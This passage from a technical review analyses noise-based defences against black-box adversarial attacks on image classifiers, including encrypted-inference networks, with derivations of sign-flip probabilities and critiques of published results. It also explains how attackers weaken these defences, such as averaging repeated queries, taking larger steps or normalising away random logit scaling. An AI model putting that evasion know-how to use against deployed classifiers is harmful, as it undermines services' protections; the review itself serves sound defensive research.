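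Their theorem compares two gradients of the score margin, the highest score minus the second highest. Let *G*_feature measure how strongly the margin responds to small changes in the features that receive the noise, and *G*_input how strongly it responds to small changes in the pixels. Nguyen and colleagues state the sizes of both the noise and the attacker's steps as variances, so their ratio of the two is the square of ν/*h*. In standard deviations, and for a model that is nearly linear close to the image, their argument leads to

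sign-flip probability ≈ (1/π) arctan(√2 × ν/*h* × *G*_feature/*G*_input).

Unlike RND's Theorem 3, this estimates the probability itself, though it assumes that the attacker steps in random directions. For noise on the input, the two gradients are the same and cancel. Noise a tenth the size of the attacker's step then flips about 4% of comparisons, and noise equal to the step flips about 30%. The probability never exceeds 50%, the point at which the comparison is no better than chance.

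The same noise is more disruptive in a layer with a larger *G*_feature, but it also causes more errors for ordinary users. In the same approximation, noise changes the label of a clean image with probability Φ(−*m*/(ν*G*_feature)), where *m* is the image's score margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 1, an image with a margin of 2 gets the wrong label about 2% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.5 about 31% of the time.

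The two formulas suggest that moving the noise to a layer that amplifies it more doesn't help by itself. If one layer amplified noise twice as much as another for every image, the defender would have to halve ν there to keep the same accuracy, and the attacker would face the same disturbance. A layer is better only if its noise mainly affects images with margins large enough to absorb it. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on VGG19, an older convolutional network, and found that the deeper layers had this property.

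Their main experiments choose the noise so that both defences reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The next table shows accuracy under attack, which is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after Square has used up to 10,000 queries. The images come from CIFAR-10, and each defence lowers clean accuracy by about two points. ViT and DeiT are transformers, a newer kind of network.

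| Network | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |

Feature noise is far better on VGG19 and only slightly better on the other three models. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed an accuracy loss of about four points, input noise was better on ResNet-50 and DeiT. Even on VGG19, the advantage of feature noise was smaller on ImageNet. At a clean accuracy of just over 71%, VGG19 classified 22.2% of images correctly under attack with feature noise and 17.8% with input noise. Input noise was also better against SignFlip, a label-only attack. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 kept 86.0% accuracy with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise, at nearly equal clean accuracy.

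Dashtbani and colleagues retested feature noise and got similar results against the Square attack. On ResNet-18, Square succeeded on 70.94% of images with feature noise and 89.84% with input noise at ν = 0.01, and feature noise reduced accuracy slightly less. The Bandit attack, however, succeeded more often with feature noise (57.48%) than with input noise (46.64%).

No single layer works best for every model. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to one layer at a time and allowed the Square attack 1,000 queries. ViT kept 77.3% accuracy with noise at layer 1 but only 48.3% at layer 11, where the gradient was about a third as large. VGG19 did best at layer 12. They conclude that a larger gradient means more robustness. That holds for most of the layers, but VGG19 was less robust to Square at layer 15 than at layer 1, even though the gradient was larger at layer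 15. Because they fixed the amount of noise rather than the clean accuracy, the test can't show which layer gives the best trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

A server that works on encrypted data could still choose a layer this way. It needs only its own weights and some sample images, so it can take the measurements before the service opens.

### How noise passes through a square activation

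In 2022, Xue and colleagues wrote that the square activations in encrypted networks make input noise decay, especially when its absolute value is less than 1. The 2026 version goes further, describing the noise as virtually ineffective by the time it reaches the output, especially in deeper networks.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose a value *z* arrives at the activation with noise *e* on top. The output changes by

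(*z* + *e*)² − *z*² = 2*ze* + *e*².

For small *e*, the first term dominates, so the activation multiplies the noise by about 2*z*. Small noise therefore shrinks when |*z*| is below one half and grows when |*z*| is above it. With *e* = 0.05 and *z* = 0.2, the change is 0.0225, less than half the original noise. With *z* = 1.5, it is 0.1525, about three times the original noise. The 2022 condition, that the noise is below 1, is correct only when *z* is zero, because the change is then just *e*².

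Several activations in a row compound the effect. Ignoring the weights between them, three square activations, each with an input of |*z*| = 0.2, reduce the noise to about 6% of its size, while three with inputs of |*z*| = 0.8 make it four times as large. The noise plausibly shrinks, since designers often rescale values to stay near zero. But Xue and colleagues don't report the values that reach their activations, so it isn't clear whether the noise shrinks or by how much.

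The *e*² term behaves differently because it is never negative. Byun and colleagues give the extreme example of a function that sums the squared pixel values. A completely black image should give zero, but with noise the average output is *d*ν². For a CIFAR-10 image at ν = 0.05, that average is 7.7, and the output varies around it by only about 0.2. A shift that is nearly the same in every query cancels out when the attacker compares two scores, so it does little to defend the model. It could still reduce accuracy if the network was trained without noise. It also violates Nguyen and colleagues' assumption that feature noise leaves the average output unchanged.

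### Why shrinking alone doesn't explain the weakness

Even where squares shrink the noise, the explanation has a problem, because the attacker's pattern passes through the same activations. Activations that multiply the noise by 0.4 also multiply a similarly small pattern by 0.4, so the attacker's comparison is as unreliable as before. This is why the sign-flip estimate for input noise contains no activation function.

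The accuracy figures don't fit the explanation either. On the CIFAR-10 network of Xue and colleagues, clean accuracy was 72.86% with RND and 74.10% with noise on the scores. If the input noise had almost disappeared before the output, it should have reduced accuracy less than the score noise did.

A better explanation may be that squaring shrinks the attacker's signal but not noise that the server adds afterwards. Suppose a pattern would have lowered the cat score by 0.2, but squaring small activations reduces that to 0.02. Input noise shrinks too, but noise of 0.1 added to the score keeps its full size and hides the difference. If so, Xue and colleagues are right to prefer noise near the output. The formula for feature noise also supports this, because noise that enters after a shrinking layer has a larger *G*_feature relative to *G*_input. As noted earlier, though, that amplification lowers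 accuracy unless it falls on the right images.

Pooling may also matter, because each convolution block in the CIFAR-10 network ends by averaging neighbouring values. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, while a broad, low-frequency wave passes through almost unchanged. PI-Attack tries those waves first, so pixel noise may hinder it less than an attack that steps in random directions. Many ordinary networks also average neighbouring values, so this effect wouldn't be specific to encryption. Xue and colleagues test neither explanation.

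### Results on a network built for encryption

Input noise protected this network poorly. With RND on CIFAR-10, targeted attacks failed 39.22% of the time and untargeted attacks 2.03%. RND-GF raised these failure rates to 56.33% and 10.39%, with a clean accuracy of 73.71%.

The untargeted figure for RND is even lower than PI-Attack's 5.62% failure rate on the undefended network, but the attacker seems to have had twice as many tries against RND. The average number of queries was about 200 in the defence test and about 100 in the attack test, so the lower figure doesn't show that the noise helped the attacker. Xue and colleagues don't include an undefended network in the defence comparison, so it is unclear whether RND gave any protection against untargeted attacks. RND clearly did protect against targeted attacks, since PI-Attack failed on only 5.78% of images without a defence, even though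 it used fewer queries.

The results on retinal photographs are no more encouraging. RND's failure rates were 46.40% for targeted attacks and 15.00% for untargeted attacks. Fine-tuning raised the targeted rate to 59.60% but lowered the untargeted rate to 10.08%.

These numbers show that RND is weak on an encrypted-style network, but Xue and colleagues would need to run the same attack on an ordinary network to show that encryption made it weaker. The 2022 version reports that RND's failure rate was about 32% lower on the adapted network than on an ordinary one. However, that figure appears alongside the doubtful 80% gap in attack success, and the 2026 version repeats the conclusion without the number. Since the Square attack also beats RND on most images in ordinary networks, much of the weakness may be unrelated to square activations.

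Adding input noise on top of score noise gave worse results. With an input noise factor of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the failure rate of untargeted attacks fell from 56.17% to 49.69%, that of targeted attacks fell from 88.04% to 83.28%, and clean accuracy dropped by about half a point. Xue and colleagues again suggest that the activations may have diminished the noise, but this would not explain drops of several points, because noise that disappears should leave the results unchanged.

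The extra noise may have produced some of the attacker's successes by itself. If an attack counts as successful as soon as one noisy answer is wrong, occasional misclassifications caused by the noise count as successes. Byun and colleagues saw something similar in a test that combined input noise with adversarial training. An attack succeeded on 42.4% of images, but on only 16.4% once they left out images that the model had misclassified from the start. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an attack as successful only if the model's average output is wrong.

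Xue and colleagues also added noise to a hidden layer, the second to last, to counter attackers who average repeated answers. Compared with noise on the scores, this raised the targeted failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.52% to 85.77% and the untargeted rate from 54.76% to 59.92%. Clean accuracy fell from 74.55% to 70.83%, a large loss for that gain. According to their description, the network's only square activations are in the convolution blocks, before this layer. If so, the noise reaches the scores through a weighted sum, which makes it Gaussian score noise with correlated errors across classes. Adding noise between the convolution blocks would be a better test of hidden-layer noise, because the noise would then pass through square activations.

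### Newer defences and the limits of encryption

Two defences from 2026 protect unencrypted models better than input noise does. Both change the model's output instead of the image. The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues adjusts the class probabilities so that they lead an attacker in the wrong direction. It doesn't change the winning class, so accuracy stays the same. On ResNet-18, the Square attack's success rate was 30.71% with this defence and 80.52% with RND.

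It also has a guaranteed lower bound on the sign-flip probability, which RND lacks. If the true and apparent downhill directions differ by an angle θ, the probability is at least θ/180° minus a correction. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°, which would give a bound of roughly 15% before the correction. The correction grows with the attacker's step size and the number of pixels, so the guarantee is meaningful only for small steps.

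An encrypted service could hardly use this method, because for every query the server would have to use comparisons to find the top two classes, calculate how each score changes with each pixel, and run an optimiser on the result.

Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, is much simpler. The server multiplies all the scores by one random number, for example between 0.5 and 10. The order of the classes stays the same, so again accuracy does not fall. On ResNet-18, the Square attack succeeded on 59.85% of images against Random Logit Scaling, compared with 79.02% against RND at ν = 0.02. The server could scale the scores while they are encrypted, since it only has to multiply them by a number it knows.

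But a client who receives all ten scores can undo the scaling. The same random factor multiplies every gap between scores, so dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes it. The attacker can then compare the rescaled scores across queries. Returning probabilities wouldn't prevent this, because the differences between their logarithms are the same scaled gaps. Dashtbani and colleagues tested an attacker who averages repeated answers, which is a slower way to deal with the randomness. Separate noise on each score has no common factor to divide out.

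## Noise added to the output scores

RPNet (2022) and RobPI (2026) are versions of one method, which defends a model by adding separate noise to each of its scores. The 2026 version adds tests against averaging attacks, but its main results for the noise match those from 2022 to the last digit.

For every query, the server draws a random number for each class from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that class's encrypted score. Xue and colleagues use σ = 0.1 in their main experiments and σ = 0.05 for handwritten digits.

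### One addition to the ciphertext

The server has to encode the noise with the same constant as the scores, and that constant can be very large by the last layer. The digit network has one convolution, one square activation and two fully connected layers. If every pixel and weight is multiplied by 100 at the start, the constant reaches 10⁸ after the square, as in the earlier example. Each fully connected layer multiplies it by another 100, so the final scores are scaled by 10¹². A score of 6.2 is then encoded as the integer 6,200,000,000,000.

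If the server draws −0.0837, it multiplies this by 10¹², rounds to a whole number and adds the result, −83,700,000,000, to the ciphertext. The client decrypts 6,116,300,000,000 and reads a score of 6.1163. With this many digits, rounding makes no practical difference. If the server used the wrong constant, such as 100, the same noise would become −8 and have no visible effect on the score.

According to *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2019), addition creates far less ciphertext noise than multiplying two ciphertexts, so the server should rarely need larger encryption settings. If all ten scores share one ciphertext, the server can add all ten random numbers in one operation. These numbers must be independent, because adding the same number to every score would leave the gaps between scores unchanged, and an attacker can search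 by watching a gap.

### Logits or probabilities

Whether σ = 0.1 is a lot of noise depends on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. Xue and colleagues state that the client receives the output of the final linear layer, the logits, but elsewhere in the paper they describe adding noise to the "output probability". Encrypted services usually leave softmax to the client because it isn't a polynomial, so in practice the server would add the noise to logits.

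Logits have no fixed range. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit without changing any predicted label, so the same noise then has half the effect. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and most are close to 0 or 1.

Suppose an attacker's pattern raises the probability of the target class from 0.0010 to 0.0012. The probability rises by only 0.0002, but the logit rises by about 0.18. Noise with σ = 0.1 would make the attacker misread the direction of this change about 10% of the time if added to the logits, and almost 50% of the time if added to the probabilities.

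Earlier experiments on unencrypted models show that a little noise on the output probabilities can stop many attacks. A year before RPNet, Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, added Gaussian noise to softmax outputs. They attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with SimBA-DCT, allowing up to 20,000 iterations. Without noise, 97.14% of targeted attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 49.85% with σ = 0.0001 and to 16.39% with σ = 0.01. Noise this small works because the changes the attacker is trying to measure are usually even smaller. In that network, a small random step changed the probability of a class other than the top one by about 0.0002 on average, and usually by much less.

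These results may not hold for an encrypted service that returns logits. Such a service also couldn't copy the whole procedure, because two of the steps require comparisons. At high noise levels, Aithal and Li kept adding noise to the original top class until it ranked first again, and they forced every output back into the range from 0 to 1.

Dashtbani and colleagues added noise with σ = 1 to the logits of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which moved the ten probabilities by an average distance of only 0.024. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 directly to ten probabilities would move them by about 0.31, 13 times as far.

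It isn't clear whether Xue and colleagues added noise to logits or to probabilities in their experiments. They report that the gap between the top two scores on CIFAR-10 is mostly above 0.5, which is possible for either. If they used probabilities, their results probably overstate how effective noise with the same σ can be in an encrypted service.

Rounding the outputs is no substitute for noise. Aithal and Li rounded them to 8, 4 and 2 bits, and the attacks succeeded as often as before. (The 2-bit result is surprising, since four possible values should hide most small changes.)

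### How often the noise misleads an attacker

Let *A* be the true change in a score between two queries. The server adds independent noise to both answers, so the client sees

*A* + σ(Δ₂ − Δ₁),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The variances of independent draws add up, so the difference between the two noise values has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. The client gets the direction wrong if this difference is larger than |*A*| and has the opposite sign. The probability of that is

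sign-flip probability = Φ(−|*A*|/(σ√2)) = ½ − ½ erf(|*A*|/(2σ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.

In the 2022 version, Xue and colleagues left out the second ½, so the printed formula gives a probability of −2% for a change of 0.1 at σ = 0.1. The 2026 version has the correct formula.

The correct formula gives these values for σ = 0.1:

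| True difference between two scores | Chance that noise reverses it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 7.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |

An attacker therefore learns almost nothing from one comparison if the pattern changes the score by 0.01, but is right about three times in four if the pattern changes it by 0.1.

This probability is exact, unlike the upper bound that Qin and colleagues proved for input noise. It requires no assumption about the network, because the noise is added after the last layer, but it assumes that the attacker measures a single score, as in PI-Attack. Many other attacks use the gap between two classes' scores. Comparing two gaps involves four noise values instead of two, but the gap often changes by more than a single score does. If a pattern lowers the cat score by 0.1 and raises the dog score by 0.1, the gap changes by 0.2, and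 the chance of misreading the change is 16% instead of 24%.

The formula also assumes that both answers contain fresh, unselected noise. In PI-Attack, however, the client compares each new answer with a stored score and replaces that score whenever a query returns a lower one, so the stored score is often low by chance.

Suppose the true cat score is 6.20, but noise of −0.15 makes the stored answer 6.05. A pattern that lowers the true score by 0.05 is then accepted only if its own noise is below −0.10, which happens 16% of the time, not the 64% given by the formula. A pattern that raises the score by 0.05 is accepted only about 2% of the time. Here the noise mostly stops the search from moving, rather than sending it in the wrong direction. An attacker can avoid the problem by measuring the starting score again.

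### How often it misleads an ordinary user

The same calculation gives the chance that noise swaps the top two classes:

½ − ½ erf(score margin/(2σ)).

For a margin of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the chance of getting the wrong one of the two classes is 0.02%, as in the table above. With the same noise, an attacker misreads a step of 0.01 almost half the time. But a user whose image has a margin of only 0.1 gets the wrong class 24% of the time.

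A defender can measure the margins on sample images and use the formula to choose σ. For example, keeping the error rate below 1% at a margin of 0.5 requires a σ of at most 0.15.

The 2026 paper treats this formula as the probability of any change of label, which is correct only with two classes. With more classes, each one could overtake the leader. A union bound covers this by adding up the individual probabilities:

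chance of a changed label ≤ the sum, over all other classes *j*, of ½ − ½ erf(*m*ⱼ/(2σ)),

where *m*ⱼ is the leader's score minus the score of class *j*. The true chance is at least as large as the formula gives for the top two classes, and no larger than this sum. With ten classes and all nine rivals 0.5 behind, it lies between 0.02% and 0.18%. With 1,000 classes, the upper bound rises to 20%. The bound overstates the risk, because several rivals can overtake the leader at once and the sum counts each of them, but the chance of an error clearly grows with the number of classes.

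*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) reduces the loss of accuracy by adding noise only when the highest probability is below a threshold. The server then adds noise with σ = 0.1 to all the probabilities. Attackers have to pass through this low-confidence region, while most ordinary images stay outside it.

On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 cut the success rate of targeted SimBA attacks from 96.5% to 2% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the noise to every image would lower accuracy by up to five points. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.7 cut SimBA's success rate from 97.14% to 15%.

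An encrypted server can't easily check the threshold because doing so requires a softmax and a comparison. The check wouldn't help much with ten classes. If the highest probability is above 0.7, the margin is at least 0.4, and noise of 0.1 swaps the top two classes at most 0.23% of the time. The check would be much more useful with 1,000 classes.

### A slower search

The sign-flip probability gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose every pattern changes the score by |*A*| and the client always adds or subtracts the pattern, whichever looks better. If the client chooses wrongly with probability *p*, its average progress per pattern is |*A*|(1 − 2*p*), which equals |*A*| erf(|*A*|/(2σ)).

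With σ = 0.1 and patterns that change the score by 0.01, the client makes about 6% of its usual progress per pattern, so it needs about 18 times as many patterns to make the same progress. If each pattern changes the score by 0.1, the client needs only about twice as many. For small changes, this multiple grows in proportion to σ/|*A*|.

In 2021, Aithal and Li calculated much larger numbers for attacks that estimate slopes. With σ = 0.01, the attacker would need about 5,000 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 billion times as many on ImageNet. For this calculation, they replaced the network with a much simpler function and assumed very small search steps. They also added the noise to probabilities, so these numbers don't apply to logits either. They add that no technique can completely stop an attacker with unlimited resources.

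None of these formulas proves that an image has no adversarial version. The noise has a mean of zero and is added after the last layer, so the network itself is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who finds an adversarial image some other way, such as on a substitute model, benefits from the second formula. If the wrong class leads by 0.5 in a ten-class network, the noise leaves the wrong label in place at least 99.8% of the time.

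Xue and colleagues call the defence "provably effective". They prove how often noise reverses one comparison, but they don't derive the number of queries an attack needs or the share of images on which it fails.

### Dynamic noise training

A larger σ misleads attackers more often, but it also changes more labels. Xue and colleagues try to reduce this trade-off by training the network on noisy images, a method they call dynamic noise training. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the program draws a random noise level between 0 and 0.25. It adds Gaussian noise at that level to each batch of training images, has the network classify them, and updates the weights to reduce the errors.

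As printed, the training noise is added to the images, although the defence adds its noise to the scores. The accompanying text suggests a different purpose for the training, which should make the network less sensitive to noise or enlarge the score margin so that score noise changes fewer labels.

Adding the noise to the images may be the better choice. A network trained with noise on its scores could learn to make all its logits ten times larger. This would increase the margins tenfold, but it would also increase every change the attacker measures tenfold, which has the same effect as dividing σ by ten. Noise on the images should instead train the network to respond less to small changes in the input, so that the attacker's patterns change the scores less and the sign-flip probability rises. Qin and colleagues found a similar benefit when they fine-tuned ordinary networks on noisy images.

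Xue and colleagues report that noise training and input noise, without noise on the scores, don't keep the attack failure rate high as the number of queries grows.

### Results on networks built for encryption

The main test uses the CIFAR-10 and retinopathy networks described earlier, with three blocks of square activations. The attacker runs PI-Attack. The score noise has σ = 0.1, and the extra input noise has a factor of 0.05. RND and RND-GF are the input-noise defences from the previous section.

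| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, untargeted failure | CIFAR-10, targeted failure | Retinopathy, clean accuracy | Retinopathy, untargeted failure | Retinopathy, targeted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 72.86% | 2.03% | 39.22% | 66.81% | 15.00% | 46.40% |
| RND-GF | 73.71% | 10.39% | 56.33% | 67.73% | 10.08% | 59.60% |
| Score noise | 74.10% | 56.17% | 88.04% | 67.91% | 49.77% | 74.14% |
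| Score noise and input noise | 73.53% | 49.69% | 83.28% | 65.82% | 36.17% | 74.53% |
| Score noise and noise training | 74.55% | 63.36% | 91.88% | 68.09% | 66.41% | 88.67% |

Score noise does much better than either form of input noise and gives slightly higher clean accuracy. Noise training improves the results in every column. Its effect is larger on the retinal photographs, where it raises the failure rate of untargeted attacks by 16.6 points, compared with 7.2 points on CIFAR-10.

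The last row may include input noise in addition to those two components. The 2022 paper's plots and its settings for handwritten digits both label the trained version as having input noise, but the table does not.

Even with the best version, 36.64% of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and 33.59% on the retinal photographs still produce an adversarial input. Targeted attacks are harder because the client needs one particular class to get the highest score.

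As with input noise, some of the untargeted successes may be due to luck, because PI-Attack as printed stops at the first noisy answer with a wrong label. If the search has reduced the margin to 0.1, each further query has at least a 24% chance of returning a wrong label, so ten queries have about a 94% chance of returning at least one.

The retinal photographs allow the fairest comparison with an undefended network, because untargeted attacks averaged about 50 queries in both tests. PI-Attack succeeded on 89.92% of images without a defence, 50.23% with score noise, and 33.59% against the version with noise training. Against RND-GF, it succeeded on 89.92%, the same as with no defence.

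The accuracy formula is harder to check because the table doesn't give the clean accuracy of an undefended network. The formula predicts few errors at σ = 0.1 if most margins exceed 0.5. The papers present their results for handwritten digits only as a plot, which shows the same ordering.

### The headline claims

In the 2026 abstract, Xue and colleagues claim to reduce attack success by about 91.9%. The number comes from the table, where 91.88% is the failure rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Some attacks fail without any defence, so this rate doesn't measure the reduction.

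The actual reduction happens to be similar in this case. Targeted success fell from 94.22% on the undefended network to 8.12%, a relative reduction of 91%. The reduction was smaller in the other three settings, at 61% for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, 63% for untargeted attacks on retinal photographs and 85% for targeted attacks on retinal photographs. These comparisons are approximate because, as noted for RND, the attackers used more queries against the defended CIFAR-10 network. In the targeted attack on retinal photographs, they used about half as many queries against the defended network as against the undefended one, which makes the defence look better than it is.

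The table doesn't support another claim in the abstract, that the defence increases the number of queries an attacker needs more than tenfold. Untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged 199.8 queries against RND, 198.2 against score noise and 199.4 with noise training. Targeted attacks averaged between 299 and 302 queries against every noise defence.

As in the attack tests, these averages seem to reflect the query limit. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 98% of images against RND and 44% against score noise but used almost the same number of queries on average, so the averages don't measure how much work a successful attack takes. Xue and colleagues also plot failure rates against the number of queries. The rates fall much faster for input noise than for score noise, but the papers don't derive a factor of ten from these curves.

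A tenfold delay seems plausible. By the rough estimate above, σ = 0.1 slows the search by a factor of ten if a typical pattern changes the score by about 0.018. Plots in the papers show that score noise reverses comparisons more often than RND does, but the papers don't report the score changes needed for a proper calculation.

### Score noise on ordinary networks

Output noise may not have such a large advantage over input noise on other models. Dashtbani and colleagues compared the two on unencrypted networks, with σ = 1 on the logits and ν = 0.02 on the pixels. The next table shows the success rate of the Square attack with up to 10,000 queries, and the drop in accuracy from each defence, in percentage points. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the last classifies ImageNet images.

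| Network | Input noise, accuracy lost | Input noise, attack success | Score noise, accuracy lost | Score noise, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.44 | 79.02% | 0.44 | 66.19% |
| WideResNet-28 | 3.95 | 76.00% | 0.32 | 68.98% |
| VGG-16 | 0.51 | 55.06% | 0.35 | 95.48% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 75.45% | 2.2 | 87.78% |

Score noise is better on the first two networks, where it stops more attacks and reduces accuracy far less. On VGG-16 it hardly slows Square but works well against Bandit, which succeeds on only 24.98% of images. Dashtbani and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be because Square's larger steps change VGG-16's logits by much more than 1.

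Javeri and colleagues found a similar split with 1,000 queries. On a ResNet-18 trained for CIFAR-10, SignAttack, which estimates only the direction of each slope, had a success rate of 38.83% with score noise (σ = 1) and 66.49% with input noise (ν = 0.01). On a ViT trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 81.44% of images with score noise and 38% with input noise. Score noise lowered the ViT's accuracy by 1.8 points, and input noise lowered it by 0.2. The larger loss fits the union bound, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and noise could move any of the others above the top-scoring class.

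The encrypted-style networks have ten classes or fewer, which suits score noise. But their logits may be on a very different scale from ResNet-18's, especially after several square activations. A server that used σ = 0.1 from RobPI, or σ = 1 from these tests, could add far too little noise or far too much.

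## Repeated queries, larger steps and other ways attackers adapt

The sign-flip formula for score noise applies to an attacker who sends each image once. But the server draws fresh noise for every query, so an attacker who knows this can send the same image several times and average the answers. Averaging partly cancels the noise and leaves the true score unchanged. Xue and colleagues call this an average inference attack, though most other researchers call it expectation over transformation.

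With *N* answers per image, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of σ/√*N*. The chance of misreading a true change *A* becomes

sign-flip probability = ½ − ½ erf(|*A*|√*N*/(2σ)).

Getting this down to 10% takes about 3.3σ²/*A*² repeats. At σ = 0.1, that means about 330 repeats of each image if the pattern changes the score by 0.01, but only 4 if it changes the score by 0.1.

### What repeats cost the attacker

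Every repeat uses up a query that could have tested a new pattern. Averaging *m* answers for each input divides the variance of the noise by *m*, but a fixed query budget then covers only one *m*th as many different inputs. In *CREDIT* (2026), which uses noise to protect models from copying, the attacker's copy of the model got much worse when the attacker averaged answers.

The rough estimate of search speed from the previous section illustrates this for a query attack. The last two columns give the number of queries the attacker needs at σ = 0.1, divided by the number needed for the same progress without noise.

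| Change in score per pattern | Repeats for a 10% error rate | Queries needed, no repeats | Queries needed, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 330 | 18 times | 410 times |
| 0.05 | 14 | 3.6 times | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 times | 4.7 times |

In this estimate, repeating queries never reduces the total number an attacker needs. Trying more patterns and accepting the mistakes is faster, but the mistakes stay in the image. With a change of 0.01 and no repeats, the attacker adds 18 times as many patterns, which makes the total alteration about four times as large in ℓ2 norm. With 330 repeats, the alteration grows by only 12%. The attacker could also run out of patterns, since PI-Attack tries each of the 3,072 only once.

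The estimate also leaves out the stalled searches described in the previous section, which happen when the stored score is low by chance. Averaging makes this less likely.

This may be why repeats help so much in practice. Nguyen and colleagues ran the Square attack with 1,000 queries against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with noise on the input. The network classified 52.9% of images correctly when the attacker sent each altered image once, and 35.0% when the attacker sent it ten times and averaged the answers, even though repeating left only a tenth as many changes to try. With 10,000 queries, accuracy was 13.3% with ten repeats and 48.8% without repeats, at a very similar noise level. Noise in the hidden layers protected the network somewhat better, leaving accuracy at 21.1% against 10,000 queries with ten repeats.

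Dashtbani and colleagues provide the closest test of score noise, adding noise with σ = 1 to the logits of ResNet-18. They allowed the Square attack 1,000 steps, regardless of how many queries each step took. The attack succeeded on 56.51% of images with one query per step, 66.41% with five and 69.91% with ten. In a separate test, the success rate was 87.18% with 25 queries per step, 88.94% with 50 and 84.36% with 100. The drop at 100 probably reflects the query limit, because the usual limit of 10,000 queries, if it applied, would have allowed only 100 steps.

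### Which attacks benefit

Qin and colleagues tested averaging in seven attacks against input noise of ν = 0.02, limiting each attack to 10,000 queries in total. The table shows how often the attacks failed. The first three attacks estimate slopes, and the other four try one change at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no repeats | CIFAR-10, ten repeats | ImageNet, no repeats | ImageNet, ten repeats |
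|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

Averaging over repeated queries helps most of the attacks, and it helps Square most reliably. Qin and colleagues mention that NES and ZO-signSGD do worse with repeats on ImageNet. In their figures, ECO also does worse on both datasets.

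NES gains little even with a larger budget. When Qin and colleagues allowed it 100,000 queries to cover ten repeats, its failure rate was still 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on ImageNet. This is largely because they used a small step, *h* = 0.001, a twentieth of the noise. By the earlier estimate for input noise, noise reverses 49% of comparisons at that step size, and ten repeats reduce that only to 46%. A step as large as the noise would reduce it to 30% without repeats.

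### A theorem that seems to limit averaging

Qin and colleagues also argue that averaging has a limited effect in theory. Their Theorem 2 covers attacks that estimate slopes. It bounds the average squared slope left at the end of the search, and the part of the bound that depends on noise has the form

*a*(½ + 2ν²/(*h*²*N*)) + *b*ν²/*h* + *c*ν⁴(*N* + 1)/(2*h*²*N*),

where *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the number of pixels and the smoothness of the network. As *N* grows, the noise in the first term disappears. The middle term stays the same, and the last one falls only to half its starting value. Qin and colleagues conclude that repeats can't remove the effect of the noise, especially when ν/*h* is large.

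But like their Theorem 1, this is an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee the defender anything. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would learn the exact average score around each image. These averages form a smoothed version of the original function that is nowhere steeper, and the attacker can search it as if there were no noise. So the terms that remain in the bound seem to come from the method of proof.

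When the defence adds noise to the scores, the average over repeated queries converges to the exact, unsmoothed score that the network would have given without the defence.

### Larger steps

An attacker can often get the same benefit without extra queries by taking larger steps. The sign-flip probability depends on |*A*|√*N*/σ, and for small steps *A* is proportional to the step size. Doubling the step therefore reduces sign errors as much as making each query four times, and a step ten times as large has the same effect as making each query a hundred times. If a pattern changes the score by 0.05, noise of σ = 0.1 makes the change appear to go in the wrong direction 36% of the time. With steps four times as large, the change would be about 0.2 and the error rate 7.9%.

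Larger steps help the attacker only up to a point, because the score stops changing in proportion to the step and a few large steps use up the total change the attacker allows. In the ImageNet tests by Qin and colleagues, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%. Square needed about twice as many queries when its size setting rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

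The most effective step size for an attack also isn't obvious in advance. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the squares in the Square attack on VGG19 with input noise. The network kept 30.6% accuracy at a setting of 0.05, 47.4% at 0.1 and 27.0% at 0.3. A defender who tested only 0.1 would have thought the network much safer than it was.

Attackers gain far more if they can also raise the limit on the total change. With score noise on ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues found that Square succeeded on 66.19% of images when it could change each pixel by up to 0.05, and on 96.44% when it could change them by up to 0.1. (VGG-16 went the other way, from 95.48% to 88.14%. A looser limit shouldn't make an attack harder, so the first figure, which made score noise look so weak on that network, may be unreliable.)

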